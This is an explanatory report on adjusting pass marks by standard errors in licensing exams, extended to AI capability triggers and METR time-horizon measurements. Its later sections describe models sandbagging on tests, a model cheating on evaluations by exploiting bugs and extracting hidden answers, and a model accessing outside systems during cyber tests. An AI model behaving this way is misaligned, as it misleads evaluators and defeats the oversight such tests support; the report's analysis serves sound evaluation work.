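In *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, Park (2022) compared the effects of different errors on one real examination. Fifteen specialists from medical schools had estimated how borderline candidates would do on the 360 questions of the 2017 Korean Medical Licensing Examination, which has a fixed pass mark of 60 percent. Park converted their estimates into yes-or-no judgments in a simulation to test a quicker method, but the figures below come from the original estimates.

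| Cut score | Amount subtracted (percentage points) | Resulting cut (%) | Candidates who would fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average | 0 | 63.5 | 9.1 |
| Minus one standard error of the cut | 1.43 | 62.1 | 7.7 |
| Minus one SEM | 1.99 | 61.5 | 6.7 |
| Minus one SD of the panelists' cuts | 5.54 | 58.0 | 3.5 |

Here the SEM and the panel's error are close in size, partly because a test with 360 questions measures candidates precisely. Using the SEM instead of the standard error of the cut would let about 34 more of the 3,259 candidates pass. Subtracting the SD would pass more than 180 candidates who would fail if the cut were set at the panel's average.

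The SD is the hardest of the three to justify. It measures disagreement between individual panelists, so subtracting it gives roughly the cut that a lenient panelist would choose, even when the panel is large enough to make its average almost certain. In a separate exercise, panelists said that between 4.0 and 10.2 percent of candidates should fail and that the cut should be between 56.25 and 69.5 percent. Park considers all four cuts acceptable. All four fall within the panelists' range for the cut, but subtracting the SD would fail fewer than 4.0 percent of candidates, the panelists' minimum.

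Like Kassab and colleagues, Park only subtracts, although the same errors could equally justify a higher cut.

The panel's error may also be larger than 1.43, because Park found that this error came mainly from differences between medical specialties. The panel had no more than two members from any specialty, and a different mix might have led to a different recommended cut. The usual formula does not account for this because it treats the 15 specialists as unrelated individuals.

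Park's SEM is an average over all candidates, which can differ from the SEM at the cut. *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores* (Nelson, 2007) describes a 70-question test with an average SEM of 3.32. At a cut of 49, one formula gave an SEM of 3.47 and another gave 3.86, so a board should ask for the SEM at the cut and how the psychometrician calculated it.

### Which error fits which question

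A board that uses the SEM takes the cut as correct and allows for how far a candidate's score may differ from their true score. The SEM is the right error to use if the board wants to give candidates the benefit of the doubt or protect the public from those who pass by luck, since both aims concern candidates whose scores differ from their true scores. Margolis and colleagues, in their chapter of NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), also use the SEM at the cut to measure how uncertain a pass or fail decision is.

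The standard error of the cut suits a board that doubts the panel, because it estimates how much the recommendations of equivalent panels would vary. Such a board could reasonably say that a cut of 128 or 132 is consistent with the panel's judgment, because another panel might well have recommended it. It could not say this of 136, one SEM above the recommendation, because a second panel would recommend 136 or more only about 3 percent of the time if panels differ only by chance in their membership.

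South Carolina mixed the two questions. Its reasons for setting cut scores below the panels' recommendations included the consistency of the panels' results, but it measured the reductions in SEMs, which reflect error in candidates' scores. A board worried about its panel would learn more from the gap between two panels' recommendations, as in the Praxis study, than from the SEM.

The panel's error, like measurement error, is not a reason to lower the cut score rather than raise it. To justify lowering it, the board needs evidence that the panel was too strict, such as a lower recommendation from a second panel.

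The third option is to combine the errors. The board then asks how far the gap between a candidate's score and the cut may be from the gap between their true score and the right standard, taking the right standard to be the average of many equivalent panels. Both errors affect that gap. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the combined error is

√(6² + 2.3²) = 6.4 points

The combined error is only 0.4 points more than the SEM alone, because squaring gives the larger error most of the weight. Even if the panel's error were 4 points, the combined error would be 7.2. For the Praxis mathematics test, combining the errors would not change any of the four alternative cuts that ETS lists, because ETS rounds each cut up to a whole number. This holds even if the board ignores the published standard errors and estimates the panels' error from the gap between the panels.

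Combining the errors is still the most complete approach for a board that wants to minimise the expected harm from wrong decisions. If a false pass is 4 times as bad as a false fail, the best cut in the hypothetical examination is 133.8 when the board is certain of the standard and 134.2 when it allows for the panel's error. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut is 128.5 in both cases. Allowing for the panel's error therefore moves the best cut only slightly, and much less than the board's view of the harms does.

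The combined figure hides a difference between the two errors. Measurement error produces a fairly steady number of wrong decisions at each sitting. The panel's error may produce hardly any extra ones, or it may fail dozens of competent people at every sitting until the board sets a new standard. A board might want to avoid that risk even if the expected number of wrong decisions is the same. Convening a second panel and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty in the panel's judgment, but moving the cut by 6.4 points does not.

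## What else can a licensing board do about scores near the cut?

Boards often move a cut because the panel's recommendation would pass or fail more people than they can accept. Some of these adjustments would be unnecessary if the panel knew beforehand what pass rate the board would accept.

### Telling the panel the board's policy first

In *Practical Issues in Standard Setting Part I* (2024), published in the journal of the Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), Gregory Cizek and Lorin Mueller describe the problem facing a board that dislikes its panel's cut. The board does not want to overrule the experts it invited, make an arbitrary change, or adopt a cut it thinks is wrong. Facilitators often try to prevent this problem by showing panelists the expected pass rate between rounds of ratings. Cizek and Mueller think this comes too late, because the facilitators have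 just told panelists to consider only the content of the questions, and some panelists will defend their first ratings. With many methods, panelists also can't easily see which ratings to change to raise or lower the total. Cizek and Mueller question why panelists should have to guess the board's preferred range if it already has one in mind.

The Historical Bookmark method adapts a common procedure called the Bookmark method, in which panelists get a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest. Each panelist places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below a fixed level, often 50 or 67 percent. The position of the bookmark determines the cut.

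In the historical version, the credentialing body looks up its highest and lowest pass rates over the past decade. It marks the page that would reproduce the highest pass rate and, further into the booklet, the page that would reproduce the lowest. Facilitators explain the markers and tell panelists that the markers are not limits, so anyone who thinks the right page is outside them should choose that page. The booklet also has extra questions around the markers, so moving a bookmark by one page is less likely to change the cut a lot.

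Cizek and Mueller have used the method for four health-related credentials and report the results of one workshop, which 18 panelists attended in June 2023. The markers were 28 pages apart, about 15 percent of the booklet. Over three rounds, the panelists' average recommendation fell from 109.2 to 105.6, and the standard deviation from 11.8 to 4.7. Afterwards, 16 panelists thought the recommended standard was about right and two thought it was too low.

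Six panelists placed a bookmark past the last marker, so they favored a stricter cut than any pass rate of the past decade would imply. Cizek and Mueller take this as a sign that the markers did not confine the panel. The markers may still have influenced these six, who might have gone even further without them. One panelist, who would have preferred to do the first round without the markers, wrote that they "instantly influenced my rating." The smaller SD does not show that the markers helped, because discussion also brought panelists closer together in the Praxis exercises, which had no markers. Measuring the markers' effect would require two panels to rate the same questions, with only one panel seeing the markers.

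The method suits an examination that has changed little. In this case, the credentialing body had made modest changes to the test's content and saw no other major change in the field or the candidates, so it expected pass rates to stay roughly the same. If the old cut was too lenient, however, the markers will pull the new cut toward the same leniency. The markers also show only pass rates, so a board that worries more about false passes than false fails still has to account for that itself. The board should not adjust the panel's cut again to bring the pass rate closer to past years, because the panel has already seen that information in the markers.

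In a second article, published by CLEAR (2025), Cizek and Mueller discuss adjustments made after the panel has finished, but they consider it better to avoid needing any.

### Asking for a range

A panel can also recommend a range of cuts and let the board choose within it. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) took this approach for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, a new licensing exam for American lawyers first given in July 2026. Each jurisdiction that uses the exam sets its own cut.

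According to Schwartz (2025), NCBE's head of psychometrics, 84 panelists from 40 jurisdictions met in May 2025. They used the Angoff method for multiple-choice questions. For written questions, they read answers from a trial examination that more than 2,000 people took in October 2024. Each panelist picked two answers per question that seemed just good enough to pass. If trained graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question would lie between 3 and 4.

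On the last day, the panelists checked the result with the Hofstee method, in which panelists state the lowest and highest cuts and the lowest and highest fail rates they would accept. The psychometrician graphs the actual fail rate at each possible cut, then draws a straight line from the point for the lowest cut and highest fail rate to the point for the highest cut and lowest fail rate. The Hofstee cut is where this line crosses the fail-rate curve. In the hypothetical examination with a mean of 145 and an SD of 20, suppose panelists would accept cuts from 124 to 136 and fail rates from 10 to 30 percent. The line crosses the curve at about 129, where 21 percent of candidates fail.

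Smith (2025) explains that an NCBE advisory panel then considered the workshop's results, a comparison of scores on the old and new examinations, and projected pass rates at different cuts. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a cut from 610 to 620 on a scale of 500 to 750. Cuts on the old examination ranged from 260 to 270, and NCBE matches the two ranges point by point, so an old cut of 266 becomes 616.

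Schwartz attributes the range to the variability of expert judgment. NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) attributes it to jurisdictions' authority to set their own standards and their need for room to weigh their own policies. The second explanation fits the exact match with the old range better, because a range based on the panel's standard error would span exactly the existing cuts only by coincidence.

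This makes the transition easier, but any problems with the old cuts carry over to the new range. Foster and Gutowski argue that the old exam is a flawed basis for the new standard, and they object to using recent graduates' performance as a baseline. ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam* also reports that some people wanted more information about the recommendation.

According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*, 25 jurisdictions had announced a cut by August 2026, all within the range.

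| Cut | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 610 | Iowa, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington |
| 612 | Guam, Palau |
| 614 | Indiana |
| 615 | Northern Mariana Islands, Oregon (July 2026 only) |
| 616 | Connecticut, District of Columbia, Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, Virgin Islands |
| 620 | Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont |

Many jurisdictions kept their old standard. Of the nine that chose 620, eight are on a list of jurisdictions with an old cut of 270 from the tutoring company Juris Education (2025). The ninth, Illinois, is not on the list, so its choice of 620 appears to be an increase. Idaho is on the list but chose 616, four points below the equivalent of its old cut. Washington chose the minimum of 610. FindLaw reports that it had already lowered its cut on the old examination by six points.

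A range limits a board more than a list of SEM adjustments does, because the board can choose only cuts that the evidence supports. The board still needs a reason for its choice, because Idaho can't tell from the range alone whether 616 is better than 620.

### Keeping the cut and testing some candidates again

A board can also leave the cut alone and collect more evidence about the candidates whose results are most in doubt. The SEM is well suited to identifying these candidates, whose scores are close enough to the cut that luck could have decided the result.

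Hays, Sen Gupta and Veitch (2008), in *The practical value of the standard error of measurement*, sorted students on a new undergraduate medical course into four bands: within one SEM of the pass mark on either side, one to two SEMs below it, two to three below, and more than three below. Of 1,571 candidates, 132 had borderline or lower scores, and 45 percent of those were more than one SEM below the mark. Some students got immediate extra teaching and retook the examination, while others repeated the year or left the course. By the third cohort, a student's band had become highly predictive of these outcomes.

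Hays and colleagues conclude that the bands help a school make confident, defensible decisions about students near the pass mark. But the bands' ability to predict who resits or repeats the year is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the school helps decide those outcomes. If staff used the bands to decide, the bands would predict the outcomes even if they revealed little about students' competence.

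On the hypothetical examination, with a cut of 130 and an SEM of 6, about 18 percent of candidates score within one SEM of the cut, but they receive about four-fifths of the wrong decisions. Suppose the board gives the candidates in this band a second, equivalent test and passes those whose two scores average at least 130. The table shows the results if their competence does not change between the tests and the measurement errors are independent.

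| What the board does | Candidates tested twice | False passes | False fails | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the panel's cut | None | 3.1% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Raises the cut by one SEM | None | 0.7% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Retests those up to one SEM below the cut | 8% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| Retests those within one SEM on either side | 18% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Retests everyone | 100% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

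A board can retest candidates who score near the cut, whether they passed or failed. This reduces both false passes and false fails, which shifting the cut cannot do, and it is almost as accurate as testing everyone twice. British medical schools with two-stage clinical examinations do something similar.

Averaging counts the earlier score, which a board ignores when it allows ordinary retakes. A candidate who scored 125 the first time needs at least 135 the second time to average 130.

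The disadvantage is that some people who scored above the cut must pass a second test to get a licence, and a few of them will fail it. They would have good reason to complain if the board announced the retest after the examination. A board that objects to retesting them can retest only those who narrowly failed, but false passes then rise from 3.1 to 3.7 percent. That may suit a board that mainly wants to give candidates the benefit of the doubt.

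A second test costs money, but that cost gives the testing body a reason to make its test more reliable. A less reliable test has a wider band around the cut, so the testing body has to test more people twice.

A board can also review the evidence it already has, which costs less. In *Pass-fail decisions for borderline performers after a summative objective structured clinical examination*, seven pharmacy students had borderline results on a ten-station clinical examination. Three assessors reviewed each student's complete results and decided whether the student was competent enough to graduate. This kind of review can catch a serious weakness that the total score hides, such as unsafe performance at one station. But assessors can't tell from the same ten stations how the student would have done on another day.

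A board that can't afford either of these can at least explain the result accurately. In the example, about four in ten of the candidates who fail by less than one SEM are competent, compared with about one in 18 of those who fail by more. The board could tell the first group that their scores were too close to the cut to show that they are below the standard. They would still fail, but they would know more when deciding whether to resit soon or study longer.

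### Making an adjustment defensible

Some boards will still want to move the cut, for instance because the panel left them to weigh the harm from wrong decisions. Outsiders can tell whether the change is capricious or merely arbitrary, as Fabrey and colleagues use the words, only if the board writes down its reasons.

Fabrey and colleagues list what accreditation standards suggest documenting about the panel's work. The list includes the method and the reason for choosing it, the number and qualifications of the panelists, and the definition of minimal competence. It also includes the effect of the cut on the pass rate and any departures from the procedure, such as ratings from a panelist who seems to have misunderstood the task. A board that changes the panel's recommendation needs a similar record of its own decision.

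In the hypothetical examination, the board could record that the panel recommended 130 by estimating borderline candidates' scores, without considering the harm from mistakes, and that the board judges a false pass to be four times as bad as a false fail. Given an SEM of 6, a standard error of the cut of 2.3 and the scores of recent candidates, this judgment leads to a cut of about 134. The board would also record the expected pass rates before and after the change, 77 and 71 percent. Critics could then dispute the four-to-one ratio or check the calculation. If the board recorded only that it had added one SEM, they could check only the size of the SEM.

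The record should also state when the adjustment starts and ends. An adjustment to one panel's cut, for example, should not carry over to the next panel's. Fabrey and colleagues report that certification bodies generally reconsider their standards about every five years, after a new study of what the job involves. An adjustment with no other end date could reasonably expire at that review.

Whether the board sets the cut before it sees the results also matters. Oregon's supreme court set a cut of 615 for the July 2026 bar examination and 620 for later ones, and NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction* listed both before the first sitting. Candidates knew the score they needed, and the court could not have chosen it to produce a particular pass rate in July. In a December 2025 order, *Acceptance of Transferred Scores From NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, the Illinois Supreme Court asked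 for a recommended cut by July 31, 2026, aimed to act on it by September 30, and barred the use of scores from other states until then. Minnesota plans to accept July 2026 scores once it has set a cut, which allows it to look at other states' results first.

California's two-SEM reduction in 2025 had a stated reason and applied to a single examination, but the court approved it after candidates had taken the test. The State Bar could not have known that the examination would go wrong, but it could have had a rule for estimating the points candidates lost in a disrupted examination and for deciding when to correct individual scores instead of the cut. With such a rule, a board can respond to an emergency without choosing the size of the adjustment while looking at the pass rate.

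## What would raising an AI capability trigger by a standard error do?

AI developers also set thresholds on tests. A capability trigger is a test result at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of threshold, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold until it has built sufficient safeguards. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in cybersecurity leads to tighter security and, if the model is released outside the company, safeguards against misuse.

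In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause was also a response to an unreleased OpenAI model having accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests.

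OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and people judge whether the evidence meets them. A board can add a standard error only to a number, so suppose instead that a developer sets its trigger at a single test score.

### A high score brings restriction

Raising an AI capability trigger by a standard error would allow more borderline models to be released without extra safeguards, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. Raising a licensing pass mark has the opposite effect and keeps more borderline candidates out of the profession, because a high score on a licensing exam earns permission to practise, while a high score on a capability test brings restrictions.

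A developer can make two kinds of mistake. In a miss, the model has reached the dangerous level but scores below the trigger, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. In a false alarm, the model has not reached that level but scores at or above the trigger.

| | Raise the threshold by one standard error | Lower the threshold by one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing examination | Protects the public: fewer false passes, more false fails | Gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt: fewer false fails, more false passes |
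| Capability trigger | Gives the developer the benefit of the doubt: fewer false alarms, more misses | Protects the public: fewer misses, more false alarms |

A developer can also protect the public without moving the trigger, by acting when the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's score reaches it. This is much the same as lowering the trigger by two standard errors. OpenAI did something similar, without a calculation, when it acted because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities.

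Tests of safeguards are an exception. A high score on them is reassuring, so raising the cut is the cautious choice, as it is in licensing. Suppose a developer will release a dangerous model only if its filters block at least 95 percent of harmful requests in a test. With 1,000 independent requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so adding one standard error raises the requirement to 95.7 percent. If the developer instead reports the share of harmful requests that get through, the cautious choice is to lower the maximum from 5 to 4.3 percent.

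A developer that added one standard error to every threshold would therefore become stricter about its filters and more lenient about its models' capabilities.

### An example with time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

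METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts at them, re-estimating the horizon each time.

The interval extends much further above 320 than below it, so it is easier to work with ratios, on a logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the interval spans 3.92 standard errors. The top of the interval is 4.29 times the bottom, which gives

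standard error = ln(4.29)/3.92 = 0.371

One standard error is therefore a factor of e^0.371, or about 1.45. This is approximate because the interval is still slightly lopsided on the logarithmic scale.

Suppose a developer has a trigger at 320 minutes. This number is only an illustration, and METR has proposed no such trigger. The table shows the effect of moving the trigger. The dates use METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024.

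| Shift | Trigger (minutes) | When the trend reaches it | Judgment of harm that would make this trigger best |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 standard errors | 670 | 95 days later | A false alarm is about 43 times as bad as a miss |
| +1 standard error | 465 | 48 days later | A false alarm is about 5 times as bad |
| None | 320 | No change | The two are equally bad |
| −1 standard error | 220 | 48 days earlier | A miss is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm |
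| −2 standard errors | 150 | 95 days earlier | A miss is about 43 times as bad |

The figures in the last column hold if, before the test, the developer considered all horizons near the trigger equally likely on the logarithmic scale. With the trigger raised to 465 minutes, a model with a true horizon of 320 minutes would set it off only about 16 percent of the time.

The delay also depends on how fast the trend is rising. METR's doubling time is 131 days if the trend is measured from 2023 instead of 2024. With a doubling time of four months, the trend would reach the two raised triggers about two and four months later.

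Models arrive one at a time, so a delay of 48 days can leave a whole model without the safeguards. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and one for its successor, Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The successor's horizon was about 12 hours (720 minutes), above even the 670-minute trigger. Raising the trigger by either amount would have let the developer release Opus 4.5 without the safeguards but required them for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 would have stayed without them unless the developer added them later.

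Scores sometimes rise so much from one model to the next that shifting the trigger by a standard error hardly matters. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. On a test with 100 one-point tasks, the formula for the conditional SEM gives at most about 5 points. A trigger at 50 percent would have caught only the second model, even if the developer had raised or lowered it by 5 points.

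METR has also revised its figures since January. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which METR published in March, explains that fixing a mistake in how the curves were fitted lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The full 20 percent would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, below the original trigger but still above the one lowered by a standard error. At an 89-day doubling time, about a month of growth would offset that reduction.

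### Where the comparison with licensing weakens

A licensing board can estimate how many mistakes a shift will prevent or cause in a large group of candidates. An AI developer decides about one model at a time, so an error rate over 1,000 hypothetical models is of little use for predicting how many mistakes it will make. *Time Horizon 1.1* has new estimates for only 14 models. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models and lists several recent ones it has not measured.

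A developer also has no stable group of candidates to compare a new model with. In licensing, the group's average helps show whether a score near the cut is more likely to be lucky or unlucky. For an AI model, the nearest substitute for that average is a forecast. Suppose the trend and the model's other results suggest a horizon of 500 minutes, but the test gives 300. If the forecast and the test are equally uncertain on the logarithmic scale, the best estimate is √(500 × 300), or about 387 minutes. The developer should then treat the model as past a 320-minute trigger, even though it scored 300.

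One miss can also affect many more people than one false pass on a licensing exam. A doctor who passes by luck treats one patient at a time, and a regulator can discipline that doctor without affecting anyone else's licence. A developer may give the same model to millions of users at once, and if it publishes the model's parameters for download, it cannot take them back. This is a reason to give a miss more weight than a false pass gets in most occupations, though how much more depends on what the model can do.

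Developers also test successive versions of a model, much as a candidate retakes an examination. If a developer adds safeguards as soon as any version reaches the trigger, more tests mean more false alarms. A version whose true horizon is one standard error below the trigger has a 16 percent chance of scoring above it. With five such versions and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58 percent. If the developer instead keeps testing until one version scores below the trigger and then releases that version, the chance of a miss is also 58 percent when it can test up to five versions whose true horizons are one standard error above the trigger.

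The errors are not independent in practice, because successive versions of a model take mostly the same tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates. A licensing candidate who resits usually gets a different edition of the examination. But if a model scores too low because the suite contains few tasks it is good at, it will probably score too low again, and so will its next version.

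However, the shared tasks make comparisons between models more precise, because some of the error affects both models' scores in the same direction. Another forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that METR's intervals overlap even for models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when two models took the same tasks, overlap is weak evidence that the test cannot tell them apart. The wide intervals matter more for a trigger, where the developer compares one model with a fixed number.

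Small steps between versions can also add up. METR (2025), a sample safety framework for developers, allows lighter checks for a new model if it scores no higher than an older, fully assessed one, "within negligible margin of error". If a developer compared each model only with the one before, five successive increases of 10 percent would lengthen the horizon by 61 percent, more than one standard error in the example. METR's framework limits this drift by requiring that any comparison model released since July 2025 has had its own full assessment.

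### The case for raising a trigger

False alarms delay useful systems. OpenAI notes in its framework that a model's cyber capabilities can help protect vulnerable computers as well as attack them. Restricting a model that was not dangerous therefore takes a tool away from the people who defend hospitals and banks without preventing severe harm. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for precautions in proportion to the risk and warns against unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine.

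The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. Extra monitoring may disrupt little, while halting a large training run can delay every product that depends on it. A developer that stops completely at its trigger therefore has more reason to demand strong evidence than one that only adds a filter.

Most of the alternative methods METR tried in its March analysis lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons. For Opus 4.6, removing publicly available tasks reduced the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in estimated task lengths might reduce it by 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure of this figure. If the true horizon is about 31 percent below the headline figure, raising the trigger by one standard error roughly cancels the overestimate.

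That would be a coincidence, however. The possible overestimate is largest for models near the limit of what the test can measure, so the same shift would be wrong for a weaker model. METR can correct the estimate directly, as it did in March. A developer may also have based its trigger on the measured horizon of a model it already knew to be safe or dangerous. If that horizon was too high by the same proportion, the trigger is too high as well, and the two errors already cancel without the shift.

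A developer might also raise its trigger because the trigger already included a safety margin. Suppose its experts thought a horizon of 465 minutes was dangerous and set the trigger at 320 to be safe. Lowering it again for uncertainty would count the same concern twice, as a licensing board does when it adds an SEM to a cut that the panel has already raised. The developer can avoid this by publishing the dangerous level and the margin as separate numbers.

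These arguments show that a higher trigger can be right, but not that one standard error is the right amount. Under the table's assumptions, raising the trigger by one standard error makes sense only if a false alarm is about five times as bad as a miss. A developer could believe that about a minor risk, but it is hard to believe when the developer itself has tied the threshold to severe harm.

### The case against

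Raising a trigger by a standard error rewards a developer for using an imprecise test. METR's earlier suite had 170 tasks, including 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.5's interval on that suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so one standard error was a factor of about 1.87. The January suite has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length.

| Test | One standard error | Trigger of 320 raised by one standard error | Lowered by one standard error |
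|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier suite | × 1.87 | About 600 minutes | About 170 minutes |
| January 2026 suite | × 1.45 | About 465 minutes | About 220 minutes |

If the trigger were raised by a standard error, a developer with a less precise test could release more capable models before its safeguards applied. If it were lowered by a standard error, that developer would meet the restrictions sooner and could postpone them by testing more precisely. The same is true of licensing examinations, but the body that saves money on a poor examination is usually not the candidate who wants to pass, whereas an AI developer often chooses the test, runs it and profits from the release.

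Raising a trigger can also put it beyond what the test can measure reliably. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. A trigger at 12 hours is within that limit, but one standard error of the same size would raise it to more than 17 hours. The developer would then have promised to act on a result that it could not measure reliably. Writing for METR (2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper warns that many people already overstate how precise the measurements are.

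The timing of the change matters too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that AI companies following the European code decide how much risk to accept, but must define their risk levels in advance. This stops them from becoming more tolerant just before a release. A developer that measured 340 minutes against a trigger of 320, and then raised the trigger by 145 minutes to allow for measurement error, would be doing what Alabama did when it saw how few teachers would pass. Setting the rule before the test would avoid this problem, but a fixed upward shift would still favor the developer.

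### Margins that work in the other direction

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already commit to using a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, apply those levels with the margin, and report the details to the EU's AI Office. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

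The margin has to allow for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users might get around. All of these make the model more dangerous than it looked, so the margin lowers a capability trigger and raises the score that the developer should require for safeguards. The code calls for a margin appropriate to the risk but gives no formula.

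METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* comes closer to a rule for setting a margin. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, mainly to illustrate a draft of the European code, and says it does not represent METR's ideal. Where a test is accurate enough, the developer expresses the margin as a percentage or proportion. The developer bases the margin's size on how accurate past evaluations were and makes it larger for more severe risks.

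If past tests underestimated models by 30 percent, this margin would reflect that, even if the standard error was small. It is also tied to severity, which answers the objection that an SEM does not measure harm. But METR's draft contains no numbers, so two developers could both follow it and choose very different margins. A standard error would at least give outsiders something to check, and a developer could use it as one part of calculating the margin.

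In METR's draft, the developer also starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive tests if the results cause concern. A developer could therefore lower the trigger for further testing without changing the trigger for restrictions. A false alarm at the lower trigger would lead only to another test, much as a licensing board can retest candidates near the cut score without failing them.

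For example, a model that scored 250 minutes would be below a trigger of 320 but above the 220 that would prompt further testing. If the developer then ran a second, equally precise set of tasks with independent errors and averaged the results on the logarithmic scale, the standard error would shrink from a factor of 1.45 to 1.30. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. That is much less than the 48 days in the example, although the developer would need to have the second set of tasks ready before the model was ready.

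## Does a standard error cover the mistakes that matter in AI capability tests?

A standard error describes how much a score would vary if testers repeated the test with similar tasks and fresh attempts. This random variation raises some scores, lowers others, and shrinks as the test gets longer. A systematic error pushes the score the same way on every repetition, so a longer test does not reduce it and the standard error does not include it. In licensing, an overly strict panel causes a similar error for all candidates.

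Suppose a model could solve 60 percent of the tasks on a test, but the testers forget to give it a tool it needs and it solves only 40 percent. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Using 10,000 tasks would reduce it to about 0.5 points, but the score would still be about 20 points too low.

### Errors that raise or lower a capability score

A high score on a capability test brings restrictions, so an error that lowers the score can leave a dangerous model unrestricted, and one that raises it can lead to unnecessary restrictions.

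| Source of error | Effect on the capability score |
|---|---|
| Testers fail to draw out what the model can do | Lowers it |
| Tasks reject correct solutions | Lowers it |
| Tasks are easier than the real work | Raises it |
| The model cheats and testers do not notice | Raises it |
| Testers count cheating as failure, but the model could have done the task honestly | Lowers it |
| The model detects the test and holds back | Lowers it |

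Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving the prompts, giving it tools or allowing it more computing time. The European Commission (2025), in its code of practice, asks developers to elicit at least as much capability as the people likely to misuse the model could. This is difficult because outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the developer puts into assessing the risk, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

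The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with the code's standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These measures reduce the error from weak elicitation but do not show how much remains.

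The number of attempts can change a score a lot. For professional-level hacking challenges, OpenAI measures whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10 percent with one attempt but 72 percent with 12. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught.

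Refusals also lower scores. On a set of questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Counting these responses as successes instead of failures would raise GPT-5.2-Thinking's score by 30 percentage points, far more than the standard error on a test of any reasonable length. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may overstate what the model knows, but it keeps refusals from hiding a dangerous ability that someone could use if they later found a way around the refusals.

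Flawed tasks can make a score too high or too low. OpenAI tests whether models can carry out a complete attack in a simulated network, but the test is easier than a real attack because the network has no defenders who might notice and interrupt, and fewer distracting details than a real one. Another OpenAI test covers only web applications, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at attacking other kinds of systems, or the reverse.

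A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so lower its capability score. On a test of behavior, it can look safer than it is. The European code calls for developers to minimize the risk of such deception, but a standard error does not reveal it, because a model that consistently holds back gets consistent scores.

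### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR (2026) found in June that one decision about scoring could matter more than all the random error in its test. While measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The model sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

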